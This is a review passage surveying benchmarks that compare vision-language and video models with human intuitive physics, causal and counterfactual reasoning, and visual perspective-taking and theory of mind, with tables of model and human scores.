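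People use that geometry much less precisely than the measuring system does. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used two objects of equal height but different centres of mass, whose tipping angles differed by 8.5 degrees. Adults judged the angles to be only 3.8 degrees apart, and children did not reliably distinguish them. Both groups also expected objects to fall over at smaller angles than they would, which the researchers call a safe-side bias.

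Gemini 4 Argon's direct answers look more like this. They changed gradually around the boundary and erred on the safe side for boxes and for blocks on a slope, predicting movement too early. But the model made the opposite mistake with stacks of blocks, judging 25 collapsing stacks to be stable. People would have to judge the same pictures before anyone could calculate how closely either system matches human judgments.

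The measuring system also works differently from human perception. It typically took about ten minutes per picture and used its tools more than 20 times, whereas participants in *Perceived Object Stability Depends on Multisensory Estimates of Gravity* saw each picture of an object at a table edge for a tenth of a second. A person with a ruler could do what the system does, but that would test deliberate problem-solving rather than intuitive physics.

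Research with infants also suggests a way to improve the video models. In *Infants' Physical World* (2004), Baillargeon describes teaching infants aged nine and a half months that height matters when a cover goes over an object. An experimenter lowered a tall cover and then a short one over the same tall object, so that the object disappeared under the first and stuck out from the second. After three such pairs, the infants noticed when a new short cover hid a tall object completely, which infants normally notice only at about 12 months. Infants did not learn this when both covers produced the same outcome, or when they couldn't compare the heights of the cover and the object side by side.

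Luo and colleagues propose something similar for video models but have not tested it. Before predicting whether a ball will fit through an opening, the model would receive two examples from another scene, one where the ball just fits and one where it is slightly too large. The examples would show which difference matters without giving away the answer.

### Scoring one video at a time

Most benchmarks for generated video score each video separately. Some use human raters or a VLM to judge whether the video looks physically plausible. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which instead compares the generated video with a recording of what really happened. The team filmed 66 physical experiments twice from each of three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a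 row of falling dominoes. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that segment, and generates the next five seconds.

The score combines four measures. The simplest marks every pixel where something moved in the real video, R, and in the generated one, G, and calculates their overlap:

spatial overlap = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|

Two other measures account for when the movement happened and how much there was, and the fourth compares pixel colours. Two recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues scaled the total to give a second real recording a score of 100.

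VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models tested, at 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell Sora's videos from real videos only 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Realism and the physics score were not significantly correlated, but eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. Sora also lost points for switching camera angles, which is an error in following instructions rather than in physics.

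Those models are now outdated, and scores have risen. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that Cosmos3-Super scored 43.8 on Physics-IQ from a single image and 59.7 from three seconds of video. The same model averaged 13.7% on FlipTest. The two results are compatible because Physics-IQ gives partial credit for movement in roughly the right place, which a model can earn by showing what usually happens in such a scene. If a model generates the same convincing fall for a stable box and an unstable one, only comparing the two videos will reveal the problem. FlipTest doesn't measure most of what Physics-IQ does, such as the speed and path of the fall.

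A score based on a recording also depends on the quality of the recording and the prompt. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 prompts were unclear or wrong and that 59 of the recordings contained movement unrelated to the effect under study. They corrected these problems, adapted the prompts to each model and changed the scoring so that every video counted equally. After these changes, Wan2.2 dropped from first to third among six newer models, and four of the 15 pairs of models switched order.

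The first frames of a scene rarely reveal an object's exact weight or friction, so a model scored against a single recording may lose points for a different but physically possible outcome. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) therefore simulated three versions of each scene with different physical properties and compared the generated video with the closest match. FlipTest reduces the same problem by scoring only the outcome, in scenes where one visible quantity is meant to determine it.

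*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) also compares videos in pairs, but it keeps the picture the same and changes the prompt. In one example, a car drives alongside a van and then either accelerates or brakes hard. The prompts describe the action but not its result. None of the nine models scored above 52% on the paired measure, and many produced two videos that were convincing separately but did not differ as they should. The models did better when the change had dramatic visible effects, scoring 40.4% for differences in force and 14.2% for differences in surface friction. Since the prompt states what has changed, the models must have trouble showing the effects of a stated cause, and not only trouble seeing differences of a few millimetres in a picture.

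## Causal learning and counterfactual questions

Causal reasoning involves different abilities, and a model can have one and lack the others. Someone watching billiards can see that the white ball set the red ball moving. To say whether the red ball would have reached the pocket if a third ball had not touched it, the observer has to imagine events that never happened. Someone finding out which switches start an unfamiliar machine does not know the rule and has to infer it from several events, by watching or by trying things out.

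### The counterfactual simulation theory

The theory of Gerstenberg and colleagues connects noticing a cause with imagining an alternative. According to the theory, people hold ball A more responsible for an outcome the more likely it is that the outcome would have been different without A:

responsibility of A = P(different outcome | the scene before the collision, with A removed)

People estimate the probability that the outcome would have been different without ball A by mentally simulating the event with the ball removed. These simulations are noisy, as in Battaglia's account of block towers, and the estimate is the share of them that end differently.

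Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B then misses a gate. To judge whether A prevented B from going through, an observer can estimate where B would have reached the wall without the collision. In this invented example, that estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 6 cm, and the far gatepost is too distant to matter. If B was heading for a point d cm inside the near gatepost, the probability that it would have gone through is Φ(d/6), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

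| Where B was heading | d | Probability that A made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Well inside the gate | 12 cm | 98% |
| Just inside the gatepost | 3 cm | 69% |
| Outside the gate | −6 cm | 16% |

In all three scenes A hits B and B misses, so an observer who considered only what happened would give A the same rating each time.

A single probability does not cover every case. If two balls hit B at once and either would have knocked it through the gate, B would still go through with one removed, yet people see both as causes. The 2021 version of the theory therefore adds other comparisons, such as whether A alone would have been enough and whether A changed how the outcome happened.

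The theory also suggests a check on models beyond accuracy. If a model judges causes as people do, its ratings of responsibility should rise and fall with its own answers about what would have happened. The five models that Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested in 2023 gave answers about colliding balls that were far from people's, so there was little to check. Most newer tests score counterfactual answers against a key, which measures accuracy but not how closely they match people's answers.

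People who watch a film with the causal moment cut out tend to remember seeing that moment if the rest of the film implies it. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports that a Gemini model partly showed this effect and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did not. A model that lacks the effect is less human-like on this test but more accurate. The test used only twenty videos, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

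### Colliding objects in CLEVRER

CLEVRER, released in 2019, consists of short simulated videos of coloured objects that slide and collide. It has four types of question: descriptive (what the video shows), explanatory (which events led to an outcome), predictive (what happens next), and counterfactual (what would have happened without one of the objects). The easier types can serve as control questions, and *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) uses them to separate failures of perception from failures of physical reasoning.

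On the three harder question types, a model marks each answer option as right or wrong and gets credit only if it marks all of them correctly. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on 1,000 of the videos. *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the PhysMind system, and *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a later one, ATW.

| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
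|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 7 | 25 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without the video | 27 | 25 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 43 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 62 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77 | 86 | 51 |
| PhysMind | 77 | 67 | 71 |
| ATW | 84 | 89 | 75 |

Without the video, Gemini 3 Flash did much better than chance on explanatory questions but not on counterfactual ones. Explanatory questions can therefore be partly answered from their wording alone, so the counterfactual scores are more trustworthy.

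GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro on counterfactual questions, although it received only eight still frames per video and Gemini received the video itself. Newer models have replaced both. Scoring by whole question exaggerates the gap between GPT-5.5's predictive and counterfactual results, because counterfactual questions usually have more options to get wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 91% of individual options correctly on predictive questions and 77% on counterfactual ones.

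PhysMind and ATW both use Gemini 3 Flash, but neither relies on it to predict the altered events. PhysMind tracks the objects, reconstructs their shapes and estimates their speed, friction, relative mass and bounciness. It then builds a simulation that reproduces the video. To answer what would have happened without a given object, it removes that object from a copy of the simulation and runs the copy. This resembles the procedure in Gerstenberg's theory, except that people are thought to run several noisy simulations, while PhysMind runs one based on its best estimate of the scene. Its answers should therefore be more definite than people's in close cases.

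The rise from 17% to 71% shows that the videos contain the information needed and that Gemini can interpret the questions well enough, but it is still unclear whether Gemini alone fails because it misjudges the objects' paths or because it cannot work out what a change would lead to.

Simulation helps less when the hidden properties of objects are hard to infer. On 384 trials from Physion++, which ask whether two objects will touch, PhysMind was right 59.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 58.1%, a difference of six trials. On ContPhy, which includes fluids and other materials that change shape, GPT-5.5 beat ATW by six points on counterfactual questions. ATW did better on real billiards, answering 85% of counterfactual questions correctly, but that score is probably based on only 20 videos.

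Writing an answer key for causal questions also requires deciding what counts as a cause. CLEVRER-Humans replaces CLEVRER's causal labels with people's judgements of the collisions. *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025), a survey, reports that people score 71.4% on this benchmark, while ALOE, a specialised network that predates current VLMs, scores 26.9%.

### Counterfactual questions about real videos

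Simulated collisions leave out most of what people reason about in daily life. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses real first-person videos of activities such as basketball, climbing and cooking. Sixteen annotators wrote the questions and correct answers, and AI models produced four wrong options for each question.

To limit shortcuts, the team removed about 39% of the questions because a text-only model, Llama 3.1, could answer them without the video. They also made two versions of every question, with the wrong options reworded and all the options reordered, and gave a model credit only if it got both right. Guessing among five options would score 4% under this rule. Fifteen people answered each version, and the team dropped questions on which the most common human answer differed from the key, which left 793 pairs.

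| Question type | Pairs | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: what happens in the video | 288 | 91% | 76% | 65% |
| Planning: steps towards a goal | 141 | 84% | 69% | 54% |
| Anticipation: what happens next | 208 | 84% | 45% | 37% |
| Counterfactual: what if something had been different | 89 | 77% | 49% | 47% |
| Hypothetical: what else could happen | 67 | 76% | 52% | 34% |
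| All | 793 | 85% | 62% | 51% |

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. Models must get both versions of a question right, but no person answered both, and the human scores seem to count single answers. People score about 60% on the hardest questions. If they had needed two independent correct answers, they could not have scored above 49%, because by definition no more than 70% of them answered any of these questions correctly. Foss and colleagues report that models lose 10 to 12 points when they must get both versions right, so the scoring may account for about half of the overall 23-point gap.

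The counterfactual score of 49% is also imprecise, and with 89 pairs it could be off by ten points in either direction. Some of the questions hardly require counterfactual thinking. One is whether another ball would be available if the player's ball got away, which a viewer can answer by spotting a second ball on the floor.

Both models are outdated, and Foss and colleagues turned off Gemini's reasoning, so the table provides little evidence about models in late 2026. Meta FAIR keeps the answers to the main set private, which protects it from memorisation. Scores on the 100 practice questions depend heavily on the format, because a model can pick the most plausible of five options without being able to tell whether any one of them is true. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) reports that the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 58% on these questions when it chose among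 lettered options, but 11.5% when it had to judge each option separately with yes or no.

Tests from 2026 include newer models. For *DMC-CF*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote yes/no questions about 1,614 real clips, averaging nine seconds, and varied how many imagined changes to the scene each question included. In an invented example, a glass falls off a table and breaks. With one change, the question is whether the glass would have survived if the floor had been covered in thick carpet. The second change adds a metal toolbox on the carpet where the glass lands.

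Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 87% of questions with one change and 63% of those with two. GPT-5.2 scored 75% and 55%. Guessing would give 50%. When the second change cancelled the effect of the first, as the toolbox does, Gemini's accuracy was 53%. It may have noticed the first change and ignored the second. But Zhang and colleagues had an AI model draw the cause-and-effect diagrams that determined the correct answers, so a mistake in a diagram could cause a right answer to be marked wrong. GPT-5.2 also received only one frame every two seconds, or about five for a typical clip.

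Not all models do worse on counterfactual questions. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) reports that, on a set of social videos, the older GPT-4o scored 85% on recognising intentions and 50% on counterfactual questions. Two models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not show this drop.

*EgoSPARK* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether correct answers rest on the right evidence. In one first-person video, a person unfolds a tortilla and then cuts it, and the model must say what would have happened without the unfolding. It must also give the times of the important events, draw boxes around the hands, tools and objects involved, and state whether one event caused or enabled another.

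GPT-6.1 Sol answered 33% of 1,639 questions correctly, and only 8.3% of those answers, about 45, came with fully correct evidence. The 8.3% figure is a poor measure of causal understanding alone, because a model that knows why the cutting was possible can still draw a box in the wrong place. The errors in linking events are more informative. VLMs often reported a dependency between two events just because they involved the same tool or object, and a specialised causal program favoured neighbouring events even when given the correct list of events. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) points out that counterfactual reasoning requires recognising when one event merely followed another, because removing the earlier event would then leave the later one unchanged.

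### Finding out what starts a machine

All these tests use familiar causal rules, such as that a hard push moves a ball. To study how people learn an unknown rule, psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the "blicket detector" in 2000. The machine lights up when someone places certain objects, called blickets, on it. The word and the machine are invented, so children can't answer from what they have been told.

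The rule can vary too. Under an OR rule, any blicket starts the machine. Under an AND rule, it starts only when all the blickets are on it together. The AND rule is harder to find. An object that starts an OR machine by itself is certainly a blicket, but if A and B start a machine together, the cause could be A, B or the combination. In earlier studies, adults who watched a fixed series of tests tended to assume an OR rule, while preschool children readily accepted an AND rule when the evidence supported it.

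Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and language models choose their own tests. The task was in text for both. There were four objects, and each could be a cause or not, which with two possible rules gives 2⁴ × 2 = 32 hypotheses. The team measured how much each test revealed by the number of hypotheses left before and after it:

information gained = log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after)

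A test that reduces 32 hypotheses to 8 yields two bits of information. The table shows how often each participant or model identified both the rule and the exact set of causes.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
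| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Most of the models had even more difficulty with AND rules than adults did, which agrees with a 2025 result that *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes. GPT-5, however, solved more AND problems than the average adult and needed slightly fewer tests when it succeeded (10.4 compared with 11.2). The comparison is rough because the 24 trials were six problems, each given four times.

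Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models scored below the top human performers under the AND rule. But they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have scored higher. The top performers were more efficient, averaging 8.5 tests.

Adults did better when they saw the results of tests they had chosen themselves. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who chose the tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched another participant's tests and saw the same outcomes. Another group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded.

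Passing this task is evidence about reasoning in words, since the models did not have to recognise the objects or see the machine light up. Blicket puzzles are no longer new to language models. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training tasks, includes text puzzles based on ACRE, a dataset that originally showed the objects and the detector in pictures. Samiei and colleagues called their objects "nexioms" to avoid familiar associations, but a new name does not change the structure of the puzzle. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes larger changes, using up to eight objects and adding an XOR ("exclusive or") rule, under which one cause can cancel another.

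### The same change on a new object

KiVA is a test of learning from pictures. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, showed an everyday object before and after a change in colour, size, number or orientation, including mirror reflection. They then asked three questions:

1. What kind of change was it, for example in size or in number?
2. How exactly did the object change, for example did it get bigger or smaller?
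3. Which of three pictures shows the same change on a different object?

The second question came only after a correct answer to the first, but everyone answered the third. Forty-two children aged three to five did ten trials each, and 250 adults covered all 1,400 changes.

Adults answered all three questions almost perfectly, and children also did well on them. The models did worse on each successive question. OpenAI's o1, the best of them, did well on colour and size but fell below the children on number and reflection. The models still made mistakes when they were told the correct rule, so they had trouble applying it as well as finding it. This could be a failure of vision or of reasoning, because a model has to tell a mirrored object from a rotated one to choose the right picture.

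Another weakness was that two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, reported a change in every trial where nothing had changed. The children's scores may be slightly inflated because the team excluded participants who failed the practice trial three times.

All four models are at least two generations old, so these results do not show that KiVA is still hard for current models. In KiVA, the child or model sees one change and applies it to a new case, whereas the blicket task lets them choose tests that could prove a rule wrong.

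### Do models imitate while children discover?

Gopnik argues that AI models lack this last step, testing an idea against the world. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares large models to writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people already know. Children imitate too, but they also discover causes for themselves by acting and revising their ideas when the result is unexpected.

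In one study of tool use, participants had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve and could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is associated with coffee, but only the pot would protect the hand. Across such problems, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The language models of the time were nearly as good as people at identifying which objects belong together, but much worse at choosing the useful one. In the blicket experiments, four-year-olds worked out how a machine operated by playing with it, while models given the children's observations in words struggled.

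Gopnik returned to the theme in a July 2026 essay in The Humanist Review, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*. In an interview with the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik also rejected the comparison of current AI systems to a golem, an artificial being that escapes its maker's control.

The GPT-5 results are evidence against the strong claim that models cannot discover an unknown causal rule by running their own tests, but only for text and a small set of possible rules. They do not show that GPT-5 learns as well as children, because the only people Samiei and colleagues tested were adults, who had done worse than children on AND rules in earlier studies. The evidence from images and video is much weaker. The benchmarks with real videos test familiar causes, and KiVA's published scores come from old models. The GPT-5 result cannot be extended to current VLMs until they have found blickets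 in pictures or video using tests they choose themselves.

A weaker version of the claim is harder to test. Yiu and colleagues suggest that if a model can reproduce an ability, people may also be able to acquire it through imitation. On this view, GPT-5's success could mean that the blicket task requires less discovery than psychologists thought. But recent models also learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning, so their success is no longer evidence of what imitation alone can achieve.

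Models that learn only by watching video cannot intervene, and Motamed and colleagues describe the worry that this makes it almost impossible for them to distinguish causes from correlations. Research on toddlers partly supports this argument. According to *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), children infer causes from actions and their results by 24 months, but they are about four before they draw similar conclusions from correlations between events that nobody brings about.

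Toddlers also learn from watching other people's actions. If they see a light come on when a hand pushes a toy car into one block, but not when the car hits another, they can infer which block turns on the light. Ordinary video contains this kind of evidence because it often shows people acting on objects. However, a model trained on video does not choose the actions, and in the experiment by Samiei and colleagues, even adults learned less from watching someone else's tests than from running their own.

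## Seeing from another viewpoint and reading intentions

Many tests of theory of mind are short stories, and small changes to familiar false-belief stories were enough to make earlier models fail. Another weakness of stories is that they state much of what the reader would otherwise have to infer. If a story says that Elsa saw the cat, the reader doesn't have to work out what she saw. In a picture, the viewer has to notice that Elsa's eyes point towards the cat and that nothing blocks her view. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* and argue that visual tasks are closer to how people read one another in daily life.

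### Two levels of perspective-taking

Level 1 perspective-taking means judging what another person can see. For example, when two people sit on opposite sides of a table, one can see a cup and judges that a cereal box hides it from the other. Level 2 means judging how things look from the other person's position. A 6 on a card lying flat between them looks like a 9 from the other side, and whatever is on one person's left is on the other's right.

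Children reach Level 1 by about age two. They manage simple Level 2 tasks at around four and keep improving into early adulthood. Adults take longer to answer Level 2 questions the further the other person's viewpoint is turned from their own, while Level 1 questions take about the same time at any angle. Psychologists infer that people answer Level 2 questions by mentally rotating the scene or themselves.

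In 2024, the leading models had only the first level of perspective-taking. *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2024) tested GPT-4o on pictures of a human figure and a cube from eight angles, ten times per picture. At six of the eight angles, GPT-4o could nearly always tell whether the cube was in front of the figure or behind it. But when the figure's viewpoint differed from the camera's by about 90 degrees or more, it failed to tell whether the cube was on the figure's left or right, or which symbol the figure saw. Without a list of possible answers, GPT-4o often read a sideways M as an E, so it was reporting how the symbol looked from the camera's viewpoint.

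Instructions to reason step by step helped GPT-4o only when the figure faced the camera directly. The instructions included a rule to swap left and right in that case, so the improvement shows that GPT-4o could apply a rule but doesn't show that it could imagine another view.

### Turning the figure by degrees

Prunty and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with 15,000 generated pictures of a person seen from above and one or two symbols on the floor. They tested four OpenAI models, all now outdated, two of which (o4-mini and o3) reason before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, by the angle between the person's viewpoint and the camera's.

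| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? | GPT-4o | 70 | 67 | 74 | 78 |
| | o4-mini | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| | o3 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Which symbol does the person see? | GPT-4o | 31 | 28 | 34 | 54 |
| | o4-mini | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| | o3 | 60 | 37 | 33 | 72 |
| Which symbol does the person see on their left (or right)? | GPT-4o | 75 | 42 | 17 | 2 |
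| | o4-mini | 80 | 47 | 25 | 28 |
| | o3 | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |

On the second question, the reasoning models did best when the person's viewpoint was close to the camera's or nearly opposite, and worst in between. People slow down steadily as the angle grows, so they don't show this dip in the middle. A model would show it if it simply turned every symbol upside down when the person faces the other way, because that rule gives the right answer near 180 degrees but the wrong one at 100.

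Some of the errors arose because the models often misjudged which way the person was facing, even though Prunty and colleagues had added an arrow to show it. When asked for the colour of the wall in front of the person, o3 was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 66%, excluding pictures where the person faced a corner. These misjudgements explain part of the failure, but not why o3 fell to 33%.

### Acting on what a partner can see

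A person may know what someone else can see and still forget to use that knowledge. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues designed the Director Task to study this. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some compartments have a back that blocks the director's view. The director asks for "the small candle". The smallest candle is in a blocked compartment, so the director must mean a larger one. In one version of the task, adults reached for the hidden candle anyway 24% of the time, and children of about six did so 52% of the time.

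Prunty and colleagues built a version of the director task with a grid of 16 compartments. In some trials, an object hidden from the director fitted the request better than the one the director meant. The four models' average accuracy fell from 88% without such an object to 35% with one. For o3, it fell from 98% to 59%.

The team also gave the models the same grids as text, with each blocked compartment marked as blocked. Accuracy was higher overall but still fell from 95% to 42%. The text version involved no images, so poor vision can't be the main cause of the drop.

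### The same models on two tasks

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on two theory-of-mind tests to see whether any one model resembles adults on both. The tests were a simpler Director Task and the Frith–Happé animated triangles, short silent films used in autism research.

One version of the Director Task for AI models had 12 scenes, each with three blocks on a table and a partition that hid one of them from the director. In one prompt, the researchers asked the model which blocks the director could see. In another, they asked which block it would move when the director said, for example, "move the largest block". The largest block was the one hidden from the director. In a third prompt, they asked both questions, one after the other.

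The films show two triangles moving for about 20 seconds. In four of the 12 films, one triangle appears to coax, mock or deceive the other. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the rest they drift at random. Each model received 16 numbered still frames from a film and described what happened. Three AI judges scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles, and from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the film's storyline. The table gives the results, and its triangle scores are for the four films about coaxing, mocking and deceiving.

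| | Knows what the director sees | Moves the right block | Moves the right block after the first question | Triangles: intention | Triangles: fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 of 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
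| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Non-autistic adults | | | | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Autistic adults | | | | 2.9 | 0.5 |

No model resembled adults on both tasks. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes on the Director Task, but it attributed much less intention to the triangles than non-autistic adults do. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to those adults on the triangles, but it chose the hidden block in all 12 scenes when asked directly.

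The team's formal comparison with people is less useful than these scores. For the Director Task, they subtracted each model's score for moving the right block from its score for knowing what the director sees, and compared the gap with published gaps for people. Those are about 0.44 for non-autistic adults, 0.34 for autistic adults and up to 0.72 for children. But a model can have a small gap because it fails both questions. Kimi K2.6's gap of 0.42 is the closest to that of non-autistic adults, although it never moved the right block. Gemini 3.0 Pro was always right, so its gap is zero, which the method counts as closer to autistic adults than to non-autistic adults.

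### What the controls rule out

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls on seven of the models, one without the partition and one with the director on the model's side of the table. Every model then chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes, so the models could compare the blocks and follow the instruction. Adding a fourth block to the original task barely changed the results, so the models were probably not losing track of too many objects. However, in the first two controls the right answer is the largest (or smallest) block in the whole picture, so a model that always interprets the request from its own viewpoint would pass.

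The controls for the triangle films are less reassuring. When the frames were numbered, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the coaxing and mocking films, less to the chasing films and the least to random drifting. Without numbers, none did. But when the team reversed the order of the frames without telling the models, which it did for four of them, the scores for intention and fit hardly changed. Those four seem to have made little use of the order of events. Intention scores reached 2.0 with a single frame, compared with 2.7 with all 16.

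The human and model scores are also not quite comparable. People watched moving films and human raters scored their descriptions, while the models saw still frames and AI judges scored theirs. Nobody checked the AI judges' scores for these descriptions against human ones. Some of the models' shortfall may therefore come from missing motion or stricter marking. The similarity to autistic adults' scores is measured by the distance between averages on four films, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as a diagnosis.

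### When the question changes the answer

The third prompt first asked what the director could see, then asked for a move. This raised the share of correct moves from 12% to 59%, which suggests that models can work out what the director sees but need a reminder to use that information. In an October 2026 follow-up, some of the same researchers found that the reminder can also make performance worse.

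Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, generated 160 new scenes and asked each question five times. They tested newer models, including several versions of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. When the models weren't asked what the director could see, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of their replies. One of the five was GPT-5.5, which in the earlier study had never chosen the right block unless it first had to report what the director could see. Unlike in the earlier study, the models reasoned before answering and were told in the prompt when the director can see a block. Either difference might explain the improvement.

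When the team added the question, the share of replies that chose the hidden block rose by 12 to 88 percentage points in all six models, even though the models mostly reported the director's view correctly. The team tested GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, only with the question, and it chose the hidden block in just 2 of 800 replies.

Guo and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- Asking how many blocks were on the table changed the choice by at most 5.4 points in the five GPT models that received this question, so it matters what the first question is about.
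- Three of the models also had to say which block the director *meant*, instead of which one they would move. Here the question about the director's view added at most 3.6 points, so it did not simply draw attention to the hidden block.
- When the prompt stated that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and could not be referring to them, fewer than 1% of replies combined a correct report with the wrong block.

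The researchers conclude that the first question changes how a model reads the second. After describing the director's view, they argue, the model takes "which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, supports this. The model took the largest block in its own view in 39% of cases with the first question and 12% without it.

In the human experiment, the instructions make clear that only objects both people can see are part of the game. The prompts in these two studies didn't specify this, so a correct report of what the other person can see, followed by a wrong move, is weak evidence that a model can't use that person's perspective. The ambiguity explains less of the failure in the study with 16 compartments, because its prompt stated that the person making the request had never seen the shelves before.

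### Goals and beliefs in moving scenes

The triangle films can be used to measure how much intention a model mentions, but they have no answer key for each triangle's goal. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 500 animations with known goals. Two simple shapes move among walls and circles in a simulated physical world. The program that moves them assigns each shape one of 36 goals, such as taking a circle to a corner or keeping the other shape away from one. Two hundred people watched 100 of the animations. They identified the goals 78% of the time and correctly judged whether the shapes were friendly, hostile or neutral 89% of the time.

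The team's explanation combines mental simulation, as in the account of block towers, with the reasoning from costs and rewards in the astronaut task. Their program, called SIMPLE, guesses the shapes' goals, relationship and strength, simulates what would follow and compares the result with the real animation:

P(animation | guess) = exp(−β × Σ‖s(t) − ŝ(t)‖)

Here s(t) is the real position of everything at time t, ŝ(t) is the simulated position, and β sets how heavily a mismatch between them counts. If β is 1, a guess whose simulation is off by 2 units in total explains the animation about 20 times better than one that is off by 5. The program keeps revising its guesses, concentrating on moments where the simulation doesn't match the animation.

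SIMPLE was about as accurate as people at identifying goals in three of four kinds of scene. In the fourth, both shapes wanted the same circle in different places, and SIMPLE scored 59% while people scored 76%. Physics matters in these scenes because two shapes pulling a circle in opposite directions move together, much like two shapes carrying it. A neural network that relied on patterns of movement never recognised these pairs as hostile. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now outdated, also fell short of people. But SIMPLE received the exact path of every object, while Gemini had to find the shapes in the video, so the comparison does not show that Gemini fell short because of weak social reasoning.

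Infants already have some of these expectations. By about ten months, they take into account how much effort a goal takes. In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds and neural networks on animations of simple moving shapes. The infants expected a shape to keep pursuing the same object, even in a new place, and to take an efficient route. The networks, trained on similar animations, did not reproduce this pattern. They were small, specialised networks rather than VLMs, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

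MMToM-QA, released in 2024, tests beliefs as well as goals. Its 600 questions combine video with text about a person's activities at home, and cover what the person wants or believes, including mistaken beliefs about where something is. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4V recognised true beliefs well but failed on false beliefs and goals. BIP-ALM, a Bayesian alternative, did better. Like SIMPLE, it finds the goal and belief that would make the person's actions most likely, but it uses a language model to estimate those probabilities. GPT-4V is several generations old, so the result is better evidence for the value of the method than for any limit of VLMs.

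### Pictures from many cultures

Al Nazi and colleagues tested whether ten open models released between 2023 and 2025 can read intentions and feelings outside Western settings. They chose 394 photographs of rituals, celebrations and other social scenes from many countries. GPT-4.1 wrote multiple-choice questions about the photographs, and human reviewers kept 5,095 questions.

The best of these models, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, was right 93.9% of the time, compared with about 98% for people on a sample. False beliefs were the hardest topic, with scores between 19% and 83%. A still photograph can't show how someone came to hold a false belief, so the question has to explain in words what the person doesn't know, which is the same weakness that short stories have.

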